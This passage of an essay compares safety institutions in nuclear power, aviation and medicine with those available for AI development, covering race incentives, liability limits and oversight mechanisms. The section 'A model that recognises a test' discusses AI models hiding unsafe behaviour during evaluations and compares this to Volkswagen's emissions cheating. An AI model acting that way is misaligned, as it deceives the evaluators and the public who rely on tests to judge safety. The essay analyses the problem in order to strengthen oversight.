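A nuclear operator does much the same work every day. An AI company does research, so it may not know what a model can do until the model does it, which may happen long before release. In an online debate about this difference among people interested in AI safety, one participant predicted that most lessons from aviation and medicine would not transfer, because checklists suit tasks that people already understand. Companies that copied them anyway might treat them as a formality and get used to ignoring the results. The participant made an exception for just culture, and for training airline crews to speak up when a captain is making a mistake.

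Some hospitals have tried to become high-reliability organisations. A group in Iowa reported a large fall in serious harm to patients, but only after about eight years of work, and its measure of harm was vague. An AI company that expects to build much more dangerous models within a few years would have to start changing its culture well before it needs the results.

These are good arguments against copying routines, but they are weaker against protected reporting, independent investigation or the power to stop work, which don't depend on people doing the same task every day. Those arrangements have to cover training and internal use, though, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Some of the regulatory studies in Hatz's survey recommend oversight through development, testing and deployment.

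### A prize no utility could win

A utility couldn't take over the country's electricity market by finishing a reactor first, but the first company to build very powerful AI may expect a prize closer to that. The larger the prize, the larger the penalty needed to make the company careful. In the two-firm race, where the prize is 100, a firm must face a loss of 375 to stay careful whatever its rival does. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, liability alone can't make it careful if it expects a prize worth more than about 27% of its assets.

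Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of an arms race and a patent race. In this model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner, and races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

Winning the AI race may be worth less than companies hope, because if Ord is right about leaks, no company will stay far ahead for long. But companies act on what they expect to gain. A bad grade from INPO could influence a regional utility that has little to gain from neglecting safety. A similar grade would probably not stop an AI company that believed it was months from winning. Stopping that company would take a rule that also binds its rivals, or a regulator that can refuse permission.

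### A model that recognises a test

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may itself behave differently when it is being inspected. At a nuclear plant, the staff might do so, which is why nobody is allowed to warn them that an inspector is coming. Navaie warns that advanced AI models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so passing one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose 10% of models are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of the unsafe ones if they don't recognise it. If none of them recognise it, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance is about 6%. If they always recognise it, the chance stays at 10%.

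Regulators met a simpler version of this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI evaluators can likewise study records of a model's ordinary work, which is a strong argument for letting them work inside the company. But these records can't show what a model would do in a situation it has never met.

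Outsiders also seem to check AI safety research only rarely. Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue acceptable goals, and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. This is a small sample, and only one person assessed it.

### What each design relied on

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that AI still relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Kroll and colleagues add that the technology industry has been slow to see its survival as dependent on safety, as nuclear power and aviation eventually did. The mechanisms that worked in those industries therefore rest on conditions that AI development only partly meets:

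| Mechanism | Condition it relied on | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer evaluation | Shared fate: an accident at one plant could close the others | Partly. A disaster could turn the public against every developer, but a careful company might also win a disgraced rival's customers |
| Confidential reporting | Frequent near misses | Yes, though nobody knows how well they predict a catastrophe |
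| Resident inspectors, delegated certification and self-regulatory organisations | A strong regulator | Mostly no. The EU can impose large fines, but American states can impose only small ones under their AI safety laws |
| Safety frameworks, safety cases and safety bonuses | Measurable performance | Partly. Evaluators can measure what a model is able to do better than whether it is safe, and it may recognise the test |
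| Compulsory insurance | Insurable losses, which Congress made possible for reactors by capping liability | For everyday failures, but not for catastrophes unless a government sets a cap or covers the rest |
| Authority to stop a launch | Time to wait: NASA could delay a shuttle without losing the flight to a rival | Only if rivals also wait or the company accepts the loss |
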